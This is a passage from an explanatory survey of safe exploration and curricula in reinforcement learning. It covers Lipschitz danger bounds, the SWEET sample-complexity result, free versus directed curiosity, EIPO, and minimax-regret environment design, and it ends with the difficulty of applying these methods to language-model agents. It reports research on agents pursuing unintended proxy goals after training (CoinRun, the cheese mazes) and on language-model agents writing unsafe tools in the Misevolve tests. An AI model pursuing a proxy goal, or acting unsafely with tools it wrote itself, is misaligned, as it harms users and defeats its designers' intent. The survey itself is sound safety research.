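The differences between the three methods matter most when a robot meets its first staircase. Roknilamouki and colleagues' reward would lead it along the edge of the region its simulator covers, which is safe only if the uncertainty map includes the stairs. Gao and colleagues' method would give the robot little warning unless it had already fallen somewhere similar. SAGE would call the expert if the model predicted danger or was uncertain enough.

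### How advance knowledge becomes safety

However cautious an agent is, it can't tell that an unvisited place is safe without an assumption that connects that place to what it already knows. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) states such an assumption explicitly. Its system plans a robot's route to a goal through unknown terrain, but it is not a reinforcement learning agent and is not driven by a curiosity bonus.

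Each place x has a danger level q(x), and the robot must stay below a known threshold. The robot doesn't know q beforehand, but it knows a limit L on how fast danger can change with distance:

|q(x) − q(z)| ≤ L·d(x, z)

Suppose the safety threshold is 5, the robot measures a danger of 2 where it stands, and danger can rise by at most 1 per metre. Every place within 3 metres is then safe, even if the robot has never been there. If danger can actually rise by 2 per metre, only places within 1.5 metres are certain to be safe, and a robot that uses the wrong limit could enter a hazard that it has classified as safe.

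Shinde and colleagues require that the robot's destination be safe, that the robot can get there through safe places, and that it has a guaranteed safe way back to its starting area. Their method therefore needs a starting area where the robot can always remain safe, and known probabilities for where each action will take it, such as how often a wheel slips. The robot learns about danger as it explores, but only by building on this initial knowledge.

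If q measures only the harm from standing in a place, a staircase breaks the assumption that q changes gradually, because the floor is harmless up to the top step and a fall begins a few centimetres later. A designer can fix this by having q measure closeness to the nearest drop, so that it rises gradually as the robot approaches. But the robot then needs a sensor that detects drops, and someone has to know to measure them before the robot starts exploring.

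## What does directing exploration cost, compared with leaving it free?

A robot that uses a drop sensor to avoid stairs learns nothing about the floor below. Any safeguard that limits where an agent goes also limits what it can learn, and even a safeguard against a minor danger can prevent a lot of learning.

Suppose that a single narrow passage joins the two halves of a building. Each crossing carries a 1% risk of an accident, and the robot needs 50 crossings to learn the far half. The chance of at least one accident is

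1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

A designer who rules out accidents altogether has to close the passage, and the robot gives up half the map.

Whether the robot should cross to the far half depends on how much harm an accident would do. Suppose an accident destroys the robot and everything it has learned, and that knowing the near half is worth 1 and the far half v. Staying put is then worth 1. Crossing, with a 0.605 chance of avoiding an accident, is worth 0.605·(1 + v) on average, so it is the better choice if v is above about 0.65. If an accident only means a repair, a much smaller v is enough. If it could injure someone, perhaps no v is large enough.

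There are options between closing the passage and leaving it open. Limiting the robot to ten crossings would carry a 9.6% chance of an accident but leave most of the far half unexplored. A handrail that cut the risk of each crossing to 0.1% would reduce the chance of an accident over 50 crossings to 4.9%. A curriculum could also help if practice in the near half taught the robot enough about buildings to learn the rest in ten crossings. The robot would then learn as much as if it had explored freely.

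Safeguards can also make agents less skilled. Agents stopped improving when a controller always took over as they neared the limit of safety, and some constrained agents in CRAX became too cautious to earn much reward. Those agents learned from task rewards, without a curiosity bonus.

### How many extra episodes safety requires

In reward-free exploration, an agent explores before anyone gives it a task, and must then be able to plan well for any task it is given. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, asked how many more episodes such an agent needs if it must also keep harm within a limit. With no task reward, their agent is driven purely by curiosity, seeking out whatever its model of the environment is least certain about.

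Without a limit on harm, good algorithms need a number of episodes that grows as

H·S²·A / ε²

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The final plan may earn up to ε less than the best possible plan, where an episode's total reward is at most 1. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

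Huang and colleagues' method, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy that people already know to be safe. Its expected cost per episode lies below the limit τ by at least a known margin κ. After each episode, the agent updates its model and calculates U(π), an upper limit on the model's error in predicting the total reward or cost of a policy π. The agent may use π in the next episode only if

predicted cost of π + U(π) ≤ τ

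As with SOOPER, the agent is allowed to do more as its model improves, and until then it repeats the baseline. It runs the permitted policy with the largest U, because it can learn the most from that policy, and stops exploring once the largest U is small. Unlike SOOPER's agent, it isn't also pursuing a task reward.

With high probability, every policy the agent uses while exploring respects the limit, and the number of episodes grows at most as

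(H·S²·A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The formula assumes that the later task comes without a safety limit. If it comes with a limit of its own, the bound rises further.

For a fixed limit, the number of episodes still grows as 1/ε² when the designer asks for more accuracy, just as it does without a limit. In this sense, safety requires "nearly no" extra samples. The factor 1/Δ² doesn't depend on ε, but it can be very large. Suppose an accident counts as 1 toward the limit, the limit is 0.01 per episode, and the robot can avoid all risk by staying at home. Then Δ is 0.01 and 1/Δ² is 10,000. The formula is an upper bound, so the real increase may be far smaller.

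### Why the theorem leaves the passage dangerous

An agent can learn all it needs about policies that are too dangerous to use on their own, and the proof relies on mixing them with a harmless baseline. If a policy has an expected cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.01, the agent can follow that policy in 2% of episodes and the baseline in the rest. The mixture has an expected cost of 0.01, which is within the limit, and the agent still collects data about the dangerous policy.

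In the building, the baseline is to stay in the near half. Suppose the limit is an expected 0.001 accidents per episode. Each crossing of the passage has a 0.01 chance of an accident, so the robot can cross in at most one episode in ten. Its 50 crossings then take about 500 episodes instead of 50, and its chance of at least one accident is still 39.5%. The robot learns the whole map and stays within the limit in every episode, but the limit spreads the total risk over more episodes without reducing it.

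Huang and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" to mean that no policy's expected cost exceeds τ, so accidents can still happen. Their theorem requires τ to be above zero, so it doesn't apply when a designer wants no accidents at all.

The theorem also assumes that every episode begins in the same state, which fails if an accident destroys the robot. The agent must know in advance which states and actions are harmful, although it doesn't know which actions lead to those states. Someone must also supply the baseline and its margin κ. Huang and colleagues state that an agent with no prior information will inevitably violate its constraints. They consider a baseline realistic because many engineered systems already have one, such as a rule-based driving program or expert settings for a mobile phone network.

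The building also has such a baseline, since the near half is safe. But knowing that the near half is safe doesn't make the passage safer, and the robot can learn about the far half only by crossing the passage. A baseline protects an agent while it knows little, but it helps later only if data from safe places also reduce uncertainty about dangerous ones.

A second version of SWEET allows for this. It covers environments with too many states to count, if a few hidden features determine what happens next. Experience in one room can then improve predictions about another. However, the agent needs a set of candidate models that includes the true one. The baseline's margin also matters more, because a smaller κ raises the required number of episodes whatever accuracy the designer asks for.

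Leaving the future task completely open also increases the exploration needed. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* also considers agents whose later task comes from a limited class of reward functions. When the required accuracy is high enough, the number of episodes such an agent needs grows with S rather than S². In a building with 1,000 distinct places, that could mean up to 1,000 times fewer episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A designer who can say roughly what the robot is for may therefore avoid far more exploration than a safety limit adds.

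### Discoveries that nobody planned

These calculations assume that people know which tasks might matter, or at least how valuable the far half of the building might be. The main argument for free exploration is that people often know neither.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, make this argument about open-ended search, a broader category than agents with a curiosity bonus. It includes any algorithm that keeps producing new things, whether by simulated evolution or by learning. They point out that AI researchers were unsure for many years what deep neural networks could do. A planner who funded only the approach that looked most promising at the time could easily have dropped neural networks.

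Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. One supports basic research of every kind and shares all its findings. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell one another. The second society would probably make much less progress, but the first might also discover better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. They use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation that brings the most benefit with the least risk, and they don't choose between the two societies.

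Steering is difficult because it is indirect. The designer of an open-ended search sets incentives and starting conditions, much as a regulator does for an economy, and the results may be only distantly related to either. Similar attempts in biology have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The fox breeders could select for tameness in every generation, whereas nobody could recall the toads after their release. These examples suggest that directing a search throughout is better than relying on well-chosen starting conditions.

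Ecoffet and colleagues also ask how much harder it is to find desirable results without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a simple test in which a search program must discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

Such a test would have to separate the loss of unwanted behaviours from the loss of safe ones. Suppose an unrestricted search finds 1,000 behaviours, 300 of which involve crashes, while a restricted search finds only 400 of them, all safe. The restricted search misses 600 behaviours, but the designer didn't want the 300 that involve crashes. The real loss is the other 300, which the restricted search missed either because they could be reached only through crashes or because it never tried them. If many good behaviours can be reached only through bad ones, a search restricted for safety will lose many good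 behaviours.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer research proposals rather than results, and say that they have few confident recommendations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes a firmer position, as its title indicates. It also points out that ordinary systems have predictable training costs, while open-ended ones need long, speculative exploration that uses a lot of resources.

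### How much guidance is too much

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) take the argument for exploration further in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. They hold that any learning system, not only a curiosity-driven agent, can keep becoming more capable only if it keeps looking for new things to learn, including things outside the simulator or data set that people prepared for it.

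Their example is a virtual assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often. Engineers then retrain it on the pages it has visited, which makes it better at using Amazon relative to other sites. Eventually it stops visiting other sites, even if their prices are much lower. Its own data can't reveal the mistake. An agent that has only practised its designer's tasks could get stuck in the same way.

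Yet Jiang and colleagues don't want exploration to be completely free. A program that searched among all possible tasks would mostly find nonsense, so they score a candidate task m by three things:

score(m) = learning potential + a·(distance from tasks already found) − b·(distance from tasks people care about)

The weight a encourages variety. The weight b "grounds" the search by keeping it near examples people have chosen. People can change the examples and the weights during the search. OMNI served a similar purpose by using a language model to filter out boring tasks.

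Suppose a is 1, and the agent can choose between an ordinary task and an odd one.

| Task | Learning potential | Distance from tasks already found | Distance from tasks people care about | Score at b = 0.5 | Score at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Odd | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.4 |

The odd task wins easily with light grounding but loses once b exceeds 1.25. That loss matters if the task is a stepping stone, something of no use in itself that makes a later discovery possible. Jiang and colleagues warn that strong grounding can make a search miss stepping stones. They cite findings from evolutionary computing, where programs that look only for novelty sometimes reach simpler and better solutions than programs that aim at the goal.

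Jiang and colleagues warn just as clearly against the opposite mistake. A program that generates endless mazes may score well on novelty while its agent learns only to solve mazes, and excellent play in Minecraft is no reason to trust an agent to drive a car. Supporters of free and directed exploration therefore disagree mostly about how large b should be, which Jiang and colleagues list as an open problem.

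Their case also leaves out the harm accidents can cause. They acknowledge that a poorly trained robot may be unsafe in the real world, and give this as one reason researchers train agents in simulators. But when they ask how a system can collect new data "safely", they mean without getting a biased sample. Their argument is strong for software that can try a stepping stone and discard it, but much weaker for a robot whose stepping stones include the passage.

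### What curiosity learns when nobody directs it

How much an agent loses by being directed depends on what it would have learned otherwise, and a curious agent left free may learn less than it could. Viteri and colleagues used the alarm machine to show that several curiosity rewards favor a lively display over a useful inspection. They also give a precise way to compare what two policies learn.

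One policy is at least as informative as another if someone with the first policy's records, who doesn't know which of the possible worlds is real, can use them to produce records that look just like those the second policy would have collected. The imitation error is zero if the match is perfect, and 0.5 if the missing fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the imitator can only toss a coin.

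With this measure, they found further failures. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. One policy learns all four facts at once. The other learns three of them, one at a time, and never learns the fourth. An agent could reward itself for how much its beliefs change at each step, by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 worlds:

all four facts at once: 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875
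three facts in turn: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

The agent gets more reward from the less informative policy because this reward counts many small changes of belief as more than one large change. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 1.875 for the first policy and 2.71 for the second, so the less informative policy still gets more reward. Rewarding information gain avoids this mistake, since the first policy gains four bits and the second only three.

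Other common rewards fail in other small examples. One encourages an agent to spread its visits over as many states as possible. In a world with three states, every policy that maximises this reward moves to a random state and stays there, without running the test that would reveal the one unknown fact. Viteri and colleagues also examined a well-known reward for discovering diverse skills. In their example, the sets of skills that maximise it look up the unknown fact at most half the time.

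Sometimes no policy can learn everything. In one example there are two unknown facts, and the agent's first action reveals one and hides the other forever. If the agent looks up the first fact with probability s, its errors are (1 − s)/2 for the first fact and s/2 for the second. An agent that always looks up the first fact knows it perfectly and has to guess the second. The environment causes this loss, not a designer's restrictions. A person who knew which fact would matter later could choose better than a curiosity-driven agent would.

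It is less clear that designers can improve on a good general curiosity reward when they don't know what will matter. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best three-step policies for 22 small sets of possible worlds under two objectives. One directly measured how useful the agent's records would be for reproducing other possible interactions, and the other was a standard reward based on squared changes in belief. When they tested the records against longer interactions, the direct objective had the lower error in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. But they designed the controls and presentation after looking at these cases, and in an earlier comparison the direct objective never won.

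These results concern policies that maximise a reward exactly. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents, and nothing happens by accident in their environments. Real agents don't fully maximise their reward, and they may pick up useful information by mistake while they learn. Still, the results weaken one assumption behind the case for leaving exploration free, that an agent rewarded for novelty will explore whatever is worth exploring.

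### Turning curiosity down when it doesn't help

Experiments had already raised doubts about a curiosity bonus that stays on all the time. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 61 Atari games, some with only the game's score as a reward and some with an added bonus from random network distillation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, but hurt performance in *James Bond*. Across all the games, the estimated probability that an agent with the bonus would outscore one without it was 0.49, or about even odds.

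A bonus can hurt performance. In one small grid, the agent earned 1 point for every step it spent at a goal near the top. A corridor along the bottom contained red dots whose positions changed at random in every episode, so the corridor never became familiar. Agents with the bonus were drawn to the dots and earned less than agents without it.

Chen and colleagues' method, EIPO, adjusts the balance during training. It trains two policies together. One maximises the task reward alone, and the other maximises

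(1 + α)·r_e + r_i

The second policy, which is the curious one, has to earn as much task reward as the first. If it earns less, the program raises α, which makes curiosity count for less. If it earns more, curiosity is evidently helping, and the program lowers α. Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the curious policy scores 10 while the first policy scores 14. Ignoring the approximations that EIPO uses, α rises by 0.1 × 4 to 1.4, and the weight of curiosity relative to the task falls from 0.50 to about 0.42.

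In the grid, α fell for the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. The agent therefore explored first and then concentrated on the goal. It did better than agents with a fixed bonus or no bonus. In the Atari games, the estimated probability of outscoring an agent without curiosity rose from 0.49 to 0.65.

The timing of the exploration bonus mattered as well as its size. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for the bonus on a selection of games, and none did consistently well. They also tried reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule, but EIPO had an estimated 0.59 probability of beating that version, partly because some games needed more exploration late in training rather than less. In *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end of training, just as α fell.

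EIPO kept the advantage of curiosity in the games where the ordinary bonus had helped, although scores in those games varied too widely to show an improvement. Its gains were less consistent when it used a different curiosity bonus, based on prediction error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the initial settings may need to suit the bonus.

So free curiosity isn't always the more productive choice, and an automatic rule can reduce it without a person deciding where the agent should go. But EIPO adjusts α according to the score, so the risk of each crossing affects α only if an accident lowers the score. If the far half of the building contains nothing that improves the robot's score, α rises and the robot crosses less often, which incidentally makes it safer. If the far half is full of rewards, α falls when crossing starts to raise the score, and the robot crosses more often.

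## Does safe behaviour last after the curriculum ends?

An agent's accident record covers only the situations it has met, and a curriculum decides which situations those are. Suppose a robot never has an accident in ordinary rooms but falls in half of all episodes that include stairs. If one training episode in 1,000 includes stairs, its accident rate is

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05%

or one fall in 2,000 episodes. If the robot then moves to a house where one episode in five includes stairs, the rate rises to 10%, although the robot behaves exactly as before. With a curriculum that left stairs out altogether, its training record would have been perfect.

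A robot might fall because it never learned to climb stairs, or it might climb them well but head for the wrong place. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

### A coin that was always in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn.

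The agent's score can look like partial success and so obscure the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often an agent gets the coin merely in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training can prevent the mistake. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when the task was to find cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location, so a designer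 can't assume that a little variety will be enough.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained on a small grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The agent learned to solve that grid without learning the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. Its performance there would not have shown what it might do if the lava moved.

These agents learned from task rewards, without a curiosity bonus. A bonus could make the problem worse in a game like CoinRun. Running right brings new scenery into view, so the bonus and the task reward would both reinforce going right. These experiments didn't test this.

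### Early goals can persist

An agent trained in stages may also keep goals from the early stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, again using task rewards alone. Each agent spent 3 million steps learning to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then spent another 3 million on a second object. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

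The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences also reflected all of their training. After the second stage, they still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, as a red cross and a red ring do, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the second object's new feature. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly.

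The mazes contained no hazards, but the result matters for a curriculum that starts with safe tasks, because an agent that behaves well in the last stage may still have goals from the first. Suppose every early task ends at a blue mat in the middle of a room, and later tasks teach the robot to fetch a ball. The robot may fetch the ball reliably and still be drawn to blue mats, including one at the top of a flight of stairs.

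### Choosing environments by regret

A program can search for the rare situations that would reveal a wrong goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method in which people specify what can vary in an environment, such as the positions of walls, and an "adversary" program chooses the details to make the agent's regret as large as possible. Regret here means the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return, rather than harm above a budget.

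Suppose a robot has to fetch a ball. In hall A, the ball lies at the far end. In hall B, it lies halfway along, and the far end is a flight of stairs. One policy looks for the ball, while the other goes to the far end, which is slightly quicker in hall A. If these are the only two policies, the best possible return is 1.00 in hall A and 0.90 in hall B.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average return if B is 1% of training | Regret in A | Regret in B |
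|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the ball | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9495 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Go to the far end | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.90 |

Training for the highest average return favours going to the far end until hall B makes up about 5.3% of training. Looking for the ball has a much lower worst-case regret, 0.05 against 0.90, however rare hall B is. Choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is called minimax regret. In practice, the adversary keeps showing the robot hall B until the robot stops heading for the stairs.

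An adversary that only tried to lower the robot's return would wall off the ball completely, and the robot would earn nothing and learn nothing. The regret in such a hall is zero because no policy could earn more, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to build it.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent in the same environments. They estimate regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. The adversary is therefore rewarded for environments that the second agent can solve and the first can't, and these have to become harder as the first agent improves. But the estimate can go wrong. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that in a car-racing game this adversary often made simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. Picking the most challenging tracks from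 randomly generated ones produced tracks more like those that people design.

### Does regret prevent the wrong goal?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether such an adversary prevents goal misgeneralisation. They call the wrong goal a proxy. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall more than some amount C short of the best return for the true goal. Hall B is a distinguishing level. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment.

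Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends with a policy within ε of the best average. If

α ≤ ε

then one of the policies that training could end with pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than β·C short of the best return after deployment. The proof is short. In levels that don't distinguish the goals, the proxy policy is also the best policy for the true goal. In the rest it can lose at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α. Suppose 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing, ε is 1%, C is 0.8 and every level after deployment is distinguishing. The policy loses at most 0.005 in training, but more than 0.8 afterwards. The theorem shows that this can happen, but doesn't say how likely it is.

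More training doesn't help if no level distinguishes the intended goal from another goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result. If both goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation, a capable agent can fit its training perfectly and still pursue the other goal elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return after deployment, for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture itself, so the agent's regret on that mixture can't exceed its worst-case regret. This bound assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. Otherwise, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

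#### Cheese, keys and chests

The agents in these experiments learned from task rewards, with no curiosity bonus, in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to open chests with keys. Keys were usually scarce, so an agent could learn to collect every key it saw, which wastes time when keys are plentiful.

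With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the first and third mazes and about 1% in the second. In the first maze, every method based on regret succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with a smaller share. The most flexible adversary, which also edited levels to make similar ones, succeeded in all three mazes even when 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing. But it used a program that solved each maze to calculate the best possible return, so it only had to estimate the agent's own return.

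In the second maze, even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training did worse at low values of α than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

The methods failed when the adversary couldn't find the right levels or recognise them. If distinguishing levels were extremely rare, it had few to copy. If there were none, it succeeded only when its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. To recognise them, it needed good estimates of regret. Without the maze-solving program, it took the best return recorded in a level as the best possible return. In the maze with keys and chests, agents seldom earned a high return by luck in distinguishing levels, so the recorded best was too low and the agent's regret looked small. The flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training in that maze.

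Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimised the agent's return. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, about 80% of the levels it kept were impossible to solve, and agents trained with it failed even in ordinary levels.

Exact regret still can't be computed in many complex tasks, so *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a better estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by "learnability", favouring those that the agent solves sometimes but hasn't mastered. However, a mouse that always goes to the corner may never find cheese elsewhere, so selecting for occasional success could exclude the levels the mouse needs.

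None of the three mazes contained anything harmful, so the results cover which goal the agent pursues but not whether it causes accidents. The adversary will look for danger only if accidents such as falls lower the agent's return. Otherwise, a robot that fetches the ball has zero regret even if it knocks someone over on the way.

### A guarantee for one distribution

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* addresses accidents directly, again with agents trained on task rewards. Its guarantee is called "probably approximately safe" because it allows a small rate of violations and a small chance that the stated rate is wrong.

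After ordinary training, the method records N runs of the agent and counts the k runs that break a safety rule. It then draws boundaries around the states from which the agent seems safe. The smallest violation rate that it can certify is

ε = (1/N) · ( k + d − 1 + √( 2·(k + d − 1)·ln(1/δ) ) )

where d is the number of adjustable values in the boundary and δ is the permitted chance of error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs break the rule, d is 11 and δ is 0.001. The observed rate is 5%, but the method can certify only about 8.9%.

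The method draws a strict boundary and a generous one. States between them are doubtful, so a second phase of training concentrates on starting points likely to lead there. This narrowed the range for the probability of a violation from 11–41% to 9–18% for the four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for the pole on a cart. The upper limits are still far too high for a machine that could hurt someone.

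The guarantee holds only for the distribution of runs that the agent produces in training. The method assumes that every starting state is safe and that training runs from each one are representative of runs after deployment. If a robot's recorded runs were all in rooms without stairs, the calculation would give no information about stairs, however large N was. The figures also apply only to a fixed policy. If the agent keeps learning, its runs will change, and curiosity gives it a particular incentive to produce unfamiliar ones.

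*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to stay safe under as many settings of the environment as possible, rather than estimating a rate for one distribution. It acknowledges that some settings may be impossible to survive. The agent has no task to perform, so the method doesn't have to trade usefulness against safety.

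### Safe training withholds dangerous cases

A curriculum that prevents accidents can exclude tasks that an adversary looking for regret would choose. Suppose an untrained robot always falls in hall B, at a cost of 1, and earns 0 out of a possible 0.90. Koprulu and colleagues' curriculum, which accepts only tasks with a low expected cost, would leave out hall B, while the adversary would choose it first. Leaving it out prevents these falls during training, but the robot then gets no evidence that going to the far end is wrong.

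Safety filters replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) raises the question of how an agent can learn to avoid danger if the filter always shields it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. CISR's students in Lunar Lander may have had a mild form of this problem, since they failed slightly more often after training than unprotected students. Unrestricted exposure to danger does not reliably solve the problem. In CRAX, starting on the most dangerous level without a cost limit helped in only one of four tasks.

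A filter can stop an accident and still teach the agent something if the agent learns that its proposed action was bad. *Learn With Imagination* limits "imaginary" violations, meaning those that would have happened without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, do something similar with a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. A common form of the rule requires that after each step

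h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

If h is a robot's distance from a ledge and ρ is 0.9, a robot one metre away may move at most 10 centimetres closer in one step, and a robot 10 centimetres away may move only one centimetre. The filter changes any action that would break this rule, and an extra reward term scores the safety of the action the agent proposed. Agents trained with the filter alone did markedly worse once the researchers removed it, while agents trained with both remained safe.

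Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot this way in simulation, using task and safety rewards without a curiosity bonus. The physical robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. This is encouraging evidence that safe behaviour can last, but someone had to write the barrier function for each task, and the training can't teach a safety rule that was left out.

Designers can also keep the safety filter on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, if the same filter stays on, it need not reduce the agent's final performance compared with the best safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter during and after training as critical, because the agent learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions by that filter. If a robot can run its filter permanently, keeping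 it on is a better plan than relying on the agent to have learned safe behaviour, though the filter must still recognise whatever dangers the robot meets later.

### Meeting danger in simulation first

The usual response is to let the agent have its accidents in a simulator, where the adversary can build any number of dangerous halls and a fall uses only computing time. Jiang says this is common practice because real-world experience is expensive and can be unsafe. But agents easily overfit to the simulated environments they train in, and they stop learning once they have mastered them.

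Varying the simulator at random is often too weak. Suppose a dangerous situation arises only when ten features of a house each take one particular setting out of four. A random generator would produce it once in

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

houses. An adversary can do better by starting from houses that already give the agent trouble and changing them a little at a time. It still needs a simulator that can represent the danger, and a reward that is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both, and they acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in just such unusual cases.

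Their second theorem also covers only levels that the adversary could have built. Suppose that, after deployment, a share u of the situations a robot meets lies outside the simulator's range. With returns between 0 and 1, and an agent that sees everything relevant, the most that can be guaranteed is that its average regret is no higher than

(1 − u)·ε + u

If ε is 0.02 and u is 0.05, this is 0.069, of which 0.05 comes from situations the simulator left out. Further training can shrink ε but not u. In an open-ended environment, u is unknown and can grow as new things appear.

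Practice in simulation may even do harm if it improves the agent's skills without correcting its goal. For example, a robot that has learned to climb stairs quickly can reach more places where it shouldn't be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning that the agent then uses its greater capability to pursue the wrong goal. If no situation available before deployment can reveal that goal, they suggest other methods, such as agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

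## Do these methods carry over to open-ended language-model agents?

The designer of a household robot can at least list the rooms, stairs and furniture that a simulator should contain, but nobody could write such a list for a language-model agent. This kind of agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of the model's text goes to tools that run code, send email or click buttons on websites, and the results come back as more text.

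The agent's state includes its instructions, everything it has written so far, every result it has received, and the condition of every computer its tools can reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages only ten tokens long is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

An open-ended language-model agent almost never meets the same state twice, so visit counts are of little use to it. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which asks a mentor for help more often as the number of dimensions grows, would ask at almost every step. Similarity between states is also a poor guide to danger. Shinde and colleagues' planner relies on danger changing gradually with distance, but a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one character from a command that deletes all the user's files.

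In CISR, people must define the teacher's trigger states in advance. No list of forbidden messages could be complete for an agent that sends email, because whether a message does harm depends on who receives it and what they already know. The agent can also write new tools, which give it actions nobody had listed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on eight language models with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair might lead the agent to write a tool, such as a program for unpacking archive files. The second task was similar, but security mattered, as when an archive might contain a malicious file path. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The researchers built the pairs around known weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower.

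Resets work only inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. If an agent ruins a simulated computer, people can restore a saved copy, but they can't take back a payment or an email. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day outside its sandbox, and one in 10,000 does irreversible harm. The chance of such harm is about 5% on the first day and

1 − 0.9999^15,000 ≈ 78%

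over a month. Designers can still write down a safety budget for such an agent, but they need a person or program that can recognise harm in text and code.

### A curiosity bonus for reasoning

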